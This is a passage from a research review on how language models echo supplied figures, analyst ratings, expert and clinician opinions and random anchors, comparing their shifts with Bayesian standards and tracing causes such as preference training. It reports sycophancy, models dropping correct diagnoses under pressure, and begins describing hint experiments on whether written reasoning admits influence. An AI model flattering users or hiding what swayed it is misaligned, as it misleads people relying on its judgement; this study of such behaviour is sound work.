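*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested models on a workplace discussion in which one of four sources disagreed with the rest. The dissenter always gave a figure, but the support for it varied. Without support, the figure had almost no influence. When the dissenter described a sound method and gave valid statistics, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 68 percent of the way from the other sources' average to the dissenter's figure. When the statistics were impossible, it still moved 67 percent of the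 way. Yet when asked to review the dissenter's claim on its own for one of the three topics, customer retention, it found the flaw every time. A model's shift toward a figure backed by reasons therefore does not necessarily mean that it has checked those reasons.

### Bayesian yardsticks

Outcomes can take months to arrive, and some questions have none. Several researchers instead compare a model's movement with what Bayes' rule would require.

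Kumaran and colleagues calculated how much Gemma's confidence should ideally change, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. Suppose a model is 75 percent sure of one option, and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy picks the other. The odds fall from 3:1 to 9:7, so the model should still be 56 percent sure of its choice. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it ideally should have. A drop 2.58 times the ideal would leave the model in this example 27 percent sure, so it would switch to the adviser's option. When the adviser agreed, the change in Gemma's confidence was about 1.1 times the ideal. The 2.58 average should be treated with some caution because the ratio can become very large when the ideal change is tiny.

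Atwell and colleagues calculated the ideal answer from the model's own stated probabilities. For example, a model might give an outcome a 50 percent chance, and rate a piece of evidence as 80 percent likely if the outcome happens and 40 percent likely if it doesn't. After seeing the evidence, it should answer 67 percent. The method doesn't require knowing what actually happened, and it works even for moral questions. It measures consistency well, but it is a poor measure of deference because the calculation leaves out the stranger's or user's opinion. Any movement away from 67 percent counts as an error, even if the opinion came from someone who knows the subject.

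Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how likely a model was to give each possible answer before and after a tool or user proposed one. A Bayesian would multiply the original odds between two answers by the strength of the new evidence. The models first shrank those odds toward even, keeping only 0.20 to 0.65 of their logarithm on arithmetic. Suppose a model considers the right answer 100 times as likely as a wrong one, and a calculator's report should count 20 to 1 for the wrong one. The right answer should still lead by 5 to 1. A model that keeps 0.4 of the logarithm starts from only about 6 to 1 and then favors the wrong answer by about 3 to 1. The same evidence also helped weak models and harmed strong ones, as one would expect if models of different ability don't sufficiently adjust how they weigh evidence.

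Echoing can also be measured by comparing how far a model's advice moves with how far it should move given the reliability of the supplied information. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) does this for financial advice that depends on a client's answer to a question about risk tolerance. People's repeated answers to that question correlated at only 0.47, and other known facts about them explained 21 percent of the variation in answers. A one-level change in the answer should therefore move the estimate of the client's attitude by (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this implies, assuming that their replies to explicit instructions show how they translate attitude into advice.

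An experiment can show whether a model moved too far only if there is a standard for how far it should have moved. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) collected models' probabilities before and after a new piece of information, in separate conversations. In 13 of 15 setups, models moved clearly further when the prompt presented the information as something they had learned than when it presented it as something "someone said". Jhang does not claim that they moved too much or too little, because the dataset records only which way each fact should push the answer, not how far.

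| Study | Blind answers | Worthless number or advice | Source varied | User against another source | Reasons varied | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hage-Youssef | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | None |
| Jhang, anchoring test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | None for the right pull |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Stated accuracy | No | No | Bayes' rule |
| Atwell and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Model's own probabilities |
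| Pradhan and Goley | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Impossible statistics should add nothing |
| Kawada and Kellis | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Bayes' rule |

None of these six studies has every control, and none compares the pull with the track record of a real adviser.

### When the blind prompt is not blind

Leaving the consensus out of the prompt doesn't produce a blind estimate if the consensus was in the model's training data. Suppose a model would estimate $2.40 from a company's accounts alone, but its training data included the analysts' forecast of $2.00, so it answers $2.10 even when the prompt omits the forecast. When the prompt includes the forecast, it answers $2.10 again. A tester comparing the two answers would conclude that the model is independent, although the first answer was already three quarters of the way from $2.40 to the consensus.

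Supplying random numbers partly solves this, since the model can't have remembered them. But memory can still distort the comparison with outcomes. A remembered consensus makes the blind estimates look more accurate than the model's own analysis, and a remembered outcome makes them nearly perfect. The efficient weight would then appear close to 1, and any deference would look like herding.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how easily existing forecasts and later information can reach a model being tested. Many test questions come from prediction websites whose forecasts may be in the model's training data or appear in its search results. Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When told that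 its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15, though it might have guessed this from earlier news. Search engines can also reveal later information when results are limited by date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American electoral politics, which the date became associated with only in 2021.

The usual remedy is to ask only about questions resolved after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. This keeps the outcome out of the training data, but not necessarily the consensus. People began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, so a model trained in 2024 could have learned their odds without knowing the result. A test of echoing needs questions that nobody had forecast before the cutoff, or a consensus that has changed a lot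 since then.

If the model can search, the tester must block pages that report the consensus as well as those that report the outcome. Paleka and colleagues recommend limiting searches to sources with reliable dates, such as a saved collection of news articles, and using older or simpler search methods that can't rank pages by what later became important. These methods may find less useful evidence, which would make the blind estimates worse and lower the efficient weight.

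Using invented companies avoids both kinds of leak. Testers can generate the true earnings, then produce accounts and analyst forecasts with known errors, so they know the efficient weight exactly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) takes this approach with reports that partly share a source and calculates the exact Bayesian answer at four levels of dependence.

A test that uses invented analysts also has to settle how much to tell the model about them. If the prompt states every error rate, the test may measure only arithmetic. In Jhang's experiments, models that received all the numbers for a textbook probability problem gave nearly exact answers. If the prompt omits the error rates, the model has to rely on what it has learned about real analysts, who may be better or worse than the invented ones. Familiar questions can also undermine a test, so Valencia-Clavijo excluded the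 best-known anchoring question, about African countries in the United Nations, from the overall results.

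## How often do models adopt ratings and expert opinions they are shown?

Published adoption rates range from zero to nearly 100 percent, depending on the model, the source and the question. These rates include cases where the model would have given the same answer without seeing the rating or opinion. Several studies report enough data to subtract those cases, but few do so.

### Analysts' stock ratings

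Hu and Zhao ran the largest test, with 19 models and 8,868 stock reports. The first sentence of each report states the analyst's rating. The models rated each company from three versions of its report: the original, a copy without the first sentence, and a copy with a false rating in that sentence. For example, a report on Oracle opened by maintaining a HOLD rating, and the false copy had SELL instead but was otherwise identical.

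GPT-5.1, which the results label GPT-5, gave the analyst's rating for 94.6 percent of the original reports and 87.4 percent of those without the rating. It adopted 33.5 percent of the false ratings.

Hu and Zhao call all three figures herding scores, but a model can't herd toward a rating it hasn't seen, so the 87.4 percent agreement without the rating has other causes. The rest of each report gives the same analyst's argument for the rating, and a model that always answered "bullish" would match 72 percent of the ratings. Seeing the true rating raised GPT-5.1's agreement by only 7.2 points.

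The false ratings are a better test, but they need a correction too. Without a rating, GPT-5.1 departed from the analyst on 12.6 percent of reports, and only on those could its blind answer have matched a false rating. At most 12.6 points of the 33.5 are therefore coincidence, and at least 20.9 are the effect of the false sentence. (The model's results for individual sectors imply slightly lower blind agreement than the published average, which would reduce the minimum effect to about 18 points.)

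| Model | Agrees with analyst, rating removed | Agrees with analyst, rating shown | Adopts false rating | Minimum effect of false rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% | 39 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% | 38 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% | 21 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% | 15 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 57.3% | 78.0% | 55.9% | 13 points |
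| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% | 0 points |

The correction changes the ranking. DeepSeek-V2-Lite adopted far more false ratings than GPT-5.1, but it disagreed with the analysts so often on its own that most of those matches could be coincidence. Gemma 7B had the lowest rate, and coincidence could account for all of it. The average across the 19 models was 38 percent, although the paper's text puts it at about 30.

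Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with stock returns. For each year, they ranked the companies by their return over the 60 trading days after the report, adjusted for the market's movement. They labeled the top 30 percent bullish, the bottom 30 percent bearish and the middle 40 percent neutral. The analysts' ratings matched these labels 33.1 percent of the time. Shuffling the ratings at random among the companies would give 32.7 percent, and answering "neutral" every time would give 40 percent.

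Most models scored 32 to 34 percent when they saw the rating, and several open models fell to about 27 percent without it. Hu and Zhao conclude that models rely on human opinions to perform well. But the ratings contained almost no information about these returns, so removing them can't have deprived the models of useful guidance. A score of 27 percent is also worse than guessing, since a model that ignored the report would score between 30 and 40 percent whatever mix of ratings it gave. Perhaps unreadable answers counted as errors, or perhaps the models' ratings tended to be the opposite of what the market did. Either way, the accuracy results are poor evidence about whether models or analysts reason better.

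### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj varied who held an opinion while keeping the opinion the same. They gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections. BoolQ questions are about a short passage in the prompt, StrategyQA questions require several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS questions call for moral judgments. In the first experiment, the prompt included a single answer attributed to one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or language models. This answer was right half the time.

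| Questions | Follows nine wrong experts | Follows nine wrong language models | Wrong without advice (range across the four models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

On a yes-or-no question, any wrong answer matches a wrong group's, so the last column shows how often a model would agree with the group without being influenced by it. On BoolQ, nine wrong language models raised agreement only about 5 points above that level, while nine wrong experts raised it about 25. Friends had about the same influence as language models.

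Bajaj and Tiganj call this "harmful conformity", and it lowered accuracy in their experiment. But nobody told the models that these experts were right only half the time, and nine real experts who agree are usually right. Llama's token probabilities give a rough idea of how much weight it gave each group. When nine experts contradicted it on BoolQ, the odds it gave to their answer typically rose by a factor of about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. If the members of each group had judged independently, those shifts would be justified if each expert were correct 71 percent of the time, each language model 60 percent and each friend 56 percent. Those are modest accuracies, so the weight given to the experts looks excessive only if the experts had influenced each other or learned from the same sources. Raw token probabilities can also exaggerate a model's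 confidence. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma's log-odds by 3.3 to make them match how often it was right.

In the second experiment, the models saw opposite answers from a person and another language model. When the person was an expert, the models rarely changed their blind answer, on about 7 percent of BoolQ and StrategyQA questions and 13 percent of ETHICS questions. When they did change it, they switched to the expert's answer 91 percent of the time on BoolQ, 95 percent on StrategyQA and 81 percent on ETHICS. When the person was a friend, they switched to the friend's answer 40, 38 and 28 percent of the time, so most changes were to the other language model's answer.

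The pricing experiment found a less tidy order, in which prestige wasn't the only thing that gave a source influence. Cohen and Hage-Youssef included consulting firms among the sources they tested, and a consultancy, CRA, published their study. CRA describes Cohen as its own, although both authors give McGill University as their affiliation. A T-shirt price from an anonymous "previous analysis" had a pull of 0.58 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.80 on GPT-5.4 Mini, nearly as much as a price from McKinsey. A price from another language model had a pull of 0.32 on Claude, about the same as an intern's, but 0.67 on GPT. When the suggestion was GPT's own usual price of $58, GPT repeated it exactly in 82 percent of runs if it came from the user's manager, and in 45 percent if it came from McKinsey.

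A source's label should matter less when the model can see how accurate the source has been. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested this by showing models ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes, then having them bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent.

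The eight models that Bo and colleagues tested in 2024 favored an algorithm over a human when placing bets. Even when the human had the better record, the smaller models bet on the human only about 31 percent of the time, according to a regression across six tasks. But when asked how much they trusted each source, the same eight models rated human experts higher, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100.

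Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller ones now bet on the better human about 93 percent of the time, so newer models are evidently much better at using a track record. Stated trust had reversed, with all six models rating the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse, though usually by a small margin. This means that findings about source labels can go out of date within two years.

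### Clinicians' diagnoses

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running each case 20 times. A model first read the case alone and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the same case with a clinician's lists and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of these lists included the correct diagnosis, while the other omitted it and recommended some harmful next steps.

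Models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average after seeing the good lists. They could have achieved this by copying, so the gain doesn't show better reasoning. After seeing the bad lists, they included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 fell from 75.5 to 65.1 percent with reasoning off, but lost only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

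The bad lists are the better guide to a second opinion's value, because they show whether the model can supply a diagnosis the clinician missed. GPT-5 without reasoning still did so in 65 percent of runs, so it remained useful. But seeing the clinician's list first made it miss about one in seven of the diagnoses it would otherwise have caught.

The harmful next steps again show why echoing has to be measured against a model's blind answers. GPT-4o repeated 78 to 90 percent of the clinician's harmful steps at least once in 20 runs, depending on how severe the harm was. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11 to 39 percent. But Gemini's overlap with the harmful steps was at most about half a percentage point higher than when it read the cases alone, so most of its harmful suggestions, though still a problem, apparently did not come from echoing the clinician.

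*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who suggests a wrong diagnosis. Seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases and were then told that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbors favored a particular wrong answer. GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 11.2 percent of all cases after the clinicians' opinion, and in 1.4 percent after the neighbors'. For Med42-8B, a small model trained for medicine, the figures were 37.3 and 5.6 percent.

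Most of the new wrong answers were the disease the clinicians had suggested, but for gpt-oss-20B only about half were. A model that switches from a correct diagnosis to a disease the clinicians didn't suggest has become less reliable, but it isn't echoing them.

The clinician and neighbor prompts also differed in wording, so Fang and colleagues ran a control with GPT-5-mini that kept the earlier conversation fixed and changed only the description of the source. The model's final accuracy was 64.9 percent with the clinician label and 71.8 percent with the neighbor label. That 7-point gap is half the 14-point gap in the main experiment, so the label matters, but probably less than the main results suggest.

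They also tested how models respond to a split among five clinicians. GPT-5-mini was right 83 percent of the time when the prompt named both the correct diagnosis and the wrong one without any votes. Its accuracy fell to 62 percent when the prompt added that only one of the five clinicians favored the correct diagnosis, and rose to 90 percent when four did. The model thus treated the votes as evidence. Four clinicians out of five are more often right than wrong in practice, so some of this deference would improve accuracy outside an experiment that deliberately makes the majority wrong.

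### Advice that arrives after a first answer

In many conversations, the model answers first and the user then brings up someone else's view. Kumaran and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and University College London, studied this with Gemma 3 12B. The model answered two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then reconsidered after seeing another model's advice. The researchers invented the other model, so they could choose its answer and its accuracy.

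When the second prompt hid Gemma's first answer, Gemma switched to the opposing option 85 percent of the time. When an adviser with 60 percent accuracy disagreed with it, Gemma switched about half the time even if it had been 92 percent confident. A Bayesian would still be about 88 percent confident after such advice and would never switch. Gemma's confidence scores, which the experimenters calculated from its token probabilities, matched its accuracy fairly well, so most of the answers it abandoned at 92 percent confidence were probably correct.

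When the prompt displayed the first answer, Gemma switched only 39 percent of the time. The lower rate came partly from a second error rather than from better judgment. Seeing its own answer, with no advice, left Gemma about 21 percentage points overconfident. Opposing advice with the answer hidden left it 30 points underconfident. With both present, the two errors partly canceled, leaving Gemma about 9 points overconfident.

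In a separate test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted wrong answer 75 percent of the time and its own correct answer only 9 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it had written. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer they could see. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

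In the pricing experiment, having its own first answer in view did not protect Claude Haiku 4.5 from adopting a suggested price. When Cohen and Hage-Youssef put a suggestion in the first prompt, Claude matched it exactly 23 percent of the time for $52 and 15 percent for $78. When they let Claude name a price first, then asked whether it was sure and mentioned the same suggestion, those rates rose to 99.6 and 97.5 percent. Whether the suggestion came from an intern or from McKinsey no longer made much difference. Claude accepted $160, well above the brief's range for this kind of shirt, 13 percent of the time after one challenge and 83 percent after up to five increasingly assertive ones. GPT-5.4 Mini never accepted $160, and it matched the moderate suggestions only 26 to 32 percent of the time after one challenge.

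The two experiments differ in their wording. Gemma was told it could change its answer if it wanted, while Claude's prompt opened with "Are you sure?", which may imply that the first price was wrong. Cohen and Hage-Youssef never asked that question without also suggesting a price, so their results can't separate the effect of being doubted from the effect of the suggested price.

Lopez and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off between accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice. When a model had chosen a wrong diagnosis, they argued for the correct one, and when it had chosen the correct diagnosis, they argued for a plausible wrong one.

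| Model | Switches to a correct diagnosis | Switches to a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen3-80B, with thinking | 12% | 7% |

Lopez and colleagues describe the models at the top as conformist and those at the bottom as dogmatic. The ratio between the columns shows how much a clinician can learn when a model switches to their diagnosis. GPT-4o switches almost equally often to right and wrong diagnoses, so a switch is almost no evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting is about four times as likely to switch when the clinician is right as when the clinician is wrong. It misses most chances to correct itself, but its switches are stronger evidence than those of GPT-5 without reasoning, which has a ratio of about two.

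### Difficulty and contrary evidence

Models seem to defer more on harder questions. They followed nine wrong experts 64 percent of the time on the moral questions in ETHICS and only about 37 percent on BoolQ, but some of the gap arises because they also made more mistakes on ETHICS without any advice. Labeling the advisers as experts rather than language models added a similar amount on both, 25 points on ETHICS and 21 on BoolQ. Gemma's latitude answers are stronger evidence, because the questions were all of one kind and only the model's confidence varied. With a 60 percent accurate adviser, Gemma nearly always switched when it was unsure, and mostly kept its answer once its confidence passed about 92 percent.

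Models also resist more when the evidence in front of them contradicts the supplied view. GPT-5.1's results on the stock reports show this indirectly. Seeing the true rating cut its disagreements with analysts by more than half, from 12.6 to 5.4 percent of reports. When it had already agreed with the analyst on its own, a false rating changed its answer in only 24 to 38 percent of cases. A true rating fits the rest of the report and a false one usually doesn't, so the difference suggests that the model was using the report as well as the rating. Gemma 7B shows an even bigger contrast, but there may be another explanation for it. Most of the true ratings were bullish, so most of the false ones had to be neutral or bearish, and a model that habitually answers "bullish" would reject those without weighing the evidence.

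Lopez and colleagues varied the evidence more directly by arguing for wrong diagnoses that differed in plausibility. In 20 of the 21 configurations, models accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than one the case contradicted, but the difference was sometimes small. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97 percent of the time for a plausible alternative and 89 percent of the time for one the patient's data contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B gave it up at least 96 percent of the time whatever the alternative.

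In the pricing experiment, neither model ever accepted $1,000 for a T-shirt. After $1,000, Claude most resisted $10, which was less than a shirt cost to make. But when Cohen and Hage-Youssef removed the target margin and customer acquisition cost from the brief, moderate suggestions had about as much influence as before. The evidence seems to have helped the models reject absurd prices without making them much more independent about reasonable ones.

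Giving reasons for a wrong opinion can make a model more or less likely to adopt it. When the clinician in the diagnostic test argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned its correct diagnosis 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when the clinician only asserted the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning its correct diagnosis 43 percent of the time after an argument and 74 percent after a bare assertion. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument more critically and treat an unexplained opinion as a clinician's authoritative judgment, but they didn't test this.

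## Why do models move toward a supplied answer, and do they say so?

A model may move toward a supplied estimate because it treats the estimate as evidence, because any number in the prompt shifts its answer, or because its training rewarded agreement. All three can happen at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

### Treating the estimate as evidence

In most experiments that vary the source's label, models move further toward an answer from a better source, as an advisor that weighs evidence should. Jhang found a similar pattern with everyday decisions. Six model setups gave the probability that one of two options was better for a person. In several setups, marking an option as the status quo or the preselected default made little difference when the prompt explained that the marking was random. But the probability always changed by more than 5 percentage points when the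 recommendation of an independent advisor, who had reviewed the person's circumstances, was switched from one option to the other.

Knowing who proposed a price helps to judge how good it is, so a rational advisor would respond to the name as well as the price. McKinsey's greater influence on T-shirt prices may therefore not be deference to status, even though Cohen and Hage-Youssef call a suggested price an "informational channel" and the authority behind it a "social channel".

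Other results are harder to explain as inference. A model with less information should rely more on a suggestion, yet moderate price suggestions had about as much influence after Cohen and Hage-Youssef removed important figures from the brief as before. Claude Opus 4.5 moved as far toward a figure backed by impossible statistics as toward one backed by valid ones. Models seem to respond to things that usually accompany good evidence, such as a respected name or a described method, without assessing the evidence itself.

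### Numbers that carry no information

If a model has been told that a number is random, moving its answer toward that number can't be sound inference. Valencia-Clavijo gave six small models a number from a source such as a spinner, asked whether a percentage, such as the share of United Nations members that are Asian countries, was above or below it, and then asked for an estimate. Raising the number from 10 to 65 raised the typical model's answer by about 7 percentage points, a pull of 0.13. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, the same two numbers changed people's answers to a similar question by 20 points, a pull of 0.36. The models were old as well as small, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

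Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the number contributed to the model's output by deleting parts of the prompt in every combination and recording how the probability of each possible answer changed. The two measures often disagreed. For example, GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher answers after the higher number, even though that number's measured contribution was smaller. The measures can disagree because the contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers from 0 to 100 percent, so it measures whether the number makes percentages in general more likely. Estimates rise when probability shifts from low percentages to high ones, and an average over all of them can miss that shift.

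#### Tracing the effect inside a model

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* looks for the internal connections that carry the effect. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman used 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each. A sentence before each question said that a slot machine had stopped on one of the wrong answers, and a control prompt had Xs in place of that number. They tested the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four models' average answers moved toward the number, by 2 to 20 percent of the range of possible answers.

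The search for the connections had three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record its internal activity.
2. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the number's gain on the correct answer.
3. Keep the highest-scoring connections as they were in the control run, replace everything else with its activity from the slot-machine run, and measure how far the model returns to its control behavior.

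For numbers that were too low, the top 5 percent of connections restored 92 percent of the control behavior in the base Qwen model, but only 41 percent in the instruction-trained Llama. Within each model, about two thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high numbers, and the connections found with one kind of number worked almost as well for the other. So a number in the prompt seems to influence the answer through a fairly general route, whether it pulls the answer up or down.

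Further training changes that route. The base and instruction-trained versions shared about two thirds of their top connections, but connections chosen from the instruction-trained Qwen restored only 29 percent of the control behavior in the base model. A developer who suppressed anchoring in a base model would therefore have to check for it again after further training. The experiment used only irrelevant numbers. If the model uses the same connections for useful forecasts, blocking them would make it ignore good evidence too.

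The effect appears in different layers in different model families. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) found it mainly in the first half of the layers of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. The later study also found it in Llama's early layers, but in Qwen it found the effect in the middle and later layers.

#### Is some anchoring unavoidable?

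*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues that models that process text from left to right can't avoid anchoring. When such a model processes a question, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from all the earlier words. An irrelevant number before the question therefore affects how the model represents the question, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the answer must depend on the number.

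That conclusion doesn't follow from their assumptions. A model that answered "42" to every question could have the same attention mechanism, and no number in the prompt would affect its answer. In a more realistic model, later layers could discard the trace. They also estimate a minimum influence of 3.2 nats, a unit of information. That much information would let someone who saw only the answer nearly always tell which of about 25 equally likely numbers had been in the prompt. This can't be true of a question the model answers correctly every time, because its answer is the same whichever number the prompt contains.

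The experiments are more useful than the proof. Across 12 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, an irrelevant number had more influence the earlier it appeared in the prompt. If the same is true of relevant estimates, an analyst's rating is especially influential when it appears in the first sentence of a report.

### Why uncertain models move more

Owusu and Feldman reported in another 2026 study, *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and that models with low confidence are susceptible even when they are right.

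If an irrelevant number triples the odds of a wrong answer against the right one, a model that gave the right answer a probability of 95 percent would drop to 86 percent and keep it. A model that gave it 55 percent would drop to 29 percent and switch, even though it was also right at first. A model that was 95 percent sure of a wrong answer would keep it for the same reason as the first model. Resistance to anchors therefore shows how strongly a model favors its answer, not whether the answer is correct.

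The slot-machine experiment fits this account. High numbers from the slot machine typically reduced the odds of the correct answer relative to the machine's number by a factor of about 10 in the base Qwen model and 1,200 in the instruction-trained one. Yet the instruction-trained model's average answer moved only about one and a half times as far as the base model's. Presumably it was so confident in many answers that even a huge change in the odds left the same answer most likely.

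Gemma was more easily moved by advice when it was unsure, which is compatible with both inference and anchoring. A model that treats advice as evidence should also be easier to move when it is unsure. If good evidence favors the other answer by 3 to 1, a model that is 55 percent sure of its answer should switch, and a model that is 95 percent sure should not.

### Do stronger and reasoning models anchor less?

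Huang and colleagues concluded that larger models anchor less than small ones, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, anchor least. They tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first said whether the answer was above or below a given number and then gave an estimate. The other 40 each followed an unrelated sentence containing a number. For example, a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114 came before a question about a pelican's weight. They counted a question as anchored if the answers changed by a statistically significant and fairly large amount.

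The smallest model was anchored on 61 percent of questions, GPT-4o on 27 percent, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B on 25 and 22 percent. This is good evidence that model size reduces anchoring but weak evidence that reasoning does. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o is about two questions, and the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning. On the 40 questions with unrelated numbers, the measure of the anchoring effect's size also counted changes in either direction between individual answers, so a model whose answers vary a lot could more easily pass the threshold for being anchored.

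*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a closer comparison, between QwQ, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5, the model it was built on. Both acted as buyers, bargaining over goods from online listings with a seller model instructed to open above its target price. The table shows how much the high opening price cost each buyer. A loss of 1 equals the gap between the buyer's target price and the most it should pay.

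| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss when warned of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ did better than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. But o1 did no better than GPT-4o until it was warned, so the ability to reason didn't by itself make o1 discount the opening price. A buyer can usually learn something from an opening price about what the seller will accept, so some of the loss may come from a reasonable inference that happened to be wrong.

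Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that stronger GPT models still anchored on a supplied number, even when told to reason step by step or to ignore it. But they used facts and experts' opinions as anchors. A stronger model may be right to respond more consistently to an expert's forecast, but no model should respond to a number from a slot machine. They also focused on whether answers moved reliably in the anchor's direction, while Huang and colleagues required a change of a minimum size. Finally, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, none of which is a reasoning model, and prompting such a model to think step by step is different from training a model to reason.

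The two sets of findings are therefore mostly compatible, and newer results support part of each. In Jhang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear shift toward numbers labeled as random. Kraishan's small study, however, found that other recent models did shift toward irrelevant numbers, even with longer reasoning. More capable models probably do anchor less on numbers labeled as random, partly because they are more confident in their answers. The effect of reasoning itself is less clear. When clinicians offered an opinion, more reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to accept wrong diagnoses but also less likely to accept correct ones. Reasoning seems to have made the model less responsive to suggestions in general, which would help against a random number but could lead it to reject good advice.

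### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages, and agreement can become a habit even if nobody intends it:

1. The developer trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further on examples of good responses to instructions.
2. People compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer.
3. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict those choices.
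4. The chat model generates many responses, and training makes the ones with high predicted scores more likely.

Any consistent bias in the second stage can carry through to the finished model. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces models' overconfidence to human raters' bias against answers that express uncertainty. A preference for agreement could carry through in the same way.

Training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong one in the model. Suppose that 60 percent of the time, raters choose a response that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't. The reward model learns to favor agreement by odds of 1.5 to 1. If the chat model was evenly split before training, and training simply matched the raters, the model would then agree 60 percent of the time. But developers often want responses that score well more consistently than that. If training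 applies five times as much pressure toward high scores, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6 to 1, and the model agrees 88 percent of the time.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed data used to train reward models and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. But the model the researchers followed through training was already somewhat sycophantic before the final stage, so these preferences can't be the whole cause.

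A more direct example came in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The link between later training and anchoring is less consistent. In the slot-machine experiment, instruction training made Qwen move further toward both low and high numbers. The same training made Llama move further toward low numbers but less far toward high ones.

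Preference training explains deference to a user better than deference to a third party. The rater often wrote the prompt, so a response that agrees with an opinion in the prompt agrees with the rater. Agreeing with an analyst's forecast flatters nobody in the conversation. If approval were the main cause, the same opinion should have much more influence when it belongs to the user than when it belongs to a third party. Atwell and colleagues found that pattern in Llama 3.2 3B but not in GPT-4o mini, and Shapira and colleagues found that credible sources influenced recent models more than users did.

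Training could still encourage deference to third parties indirectly. A rater who can't check a diagnosis may prefer the response that matches an expert's opinion, and a model trained on such choices would learn to follow experts. In a source-label experiment, this habit would look the same as inference from the expert's reliability.

### Does the written reasoning admit the influence?

A reasoning model's written working might seem to be the obvious place to look for echoing. Researchers test whether it admits an influence with a *hint experiment*:

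1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
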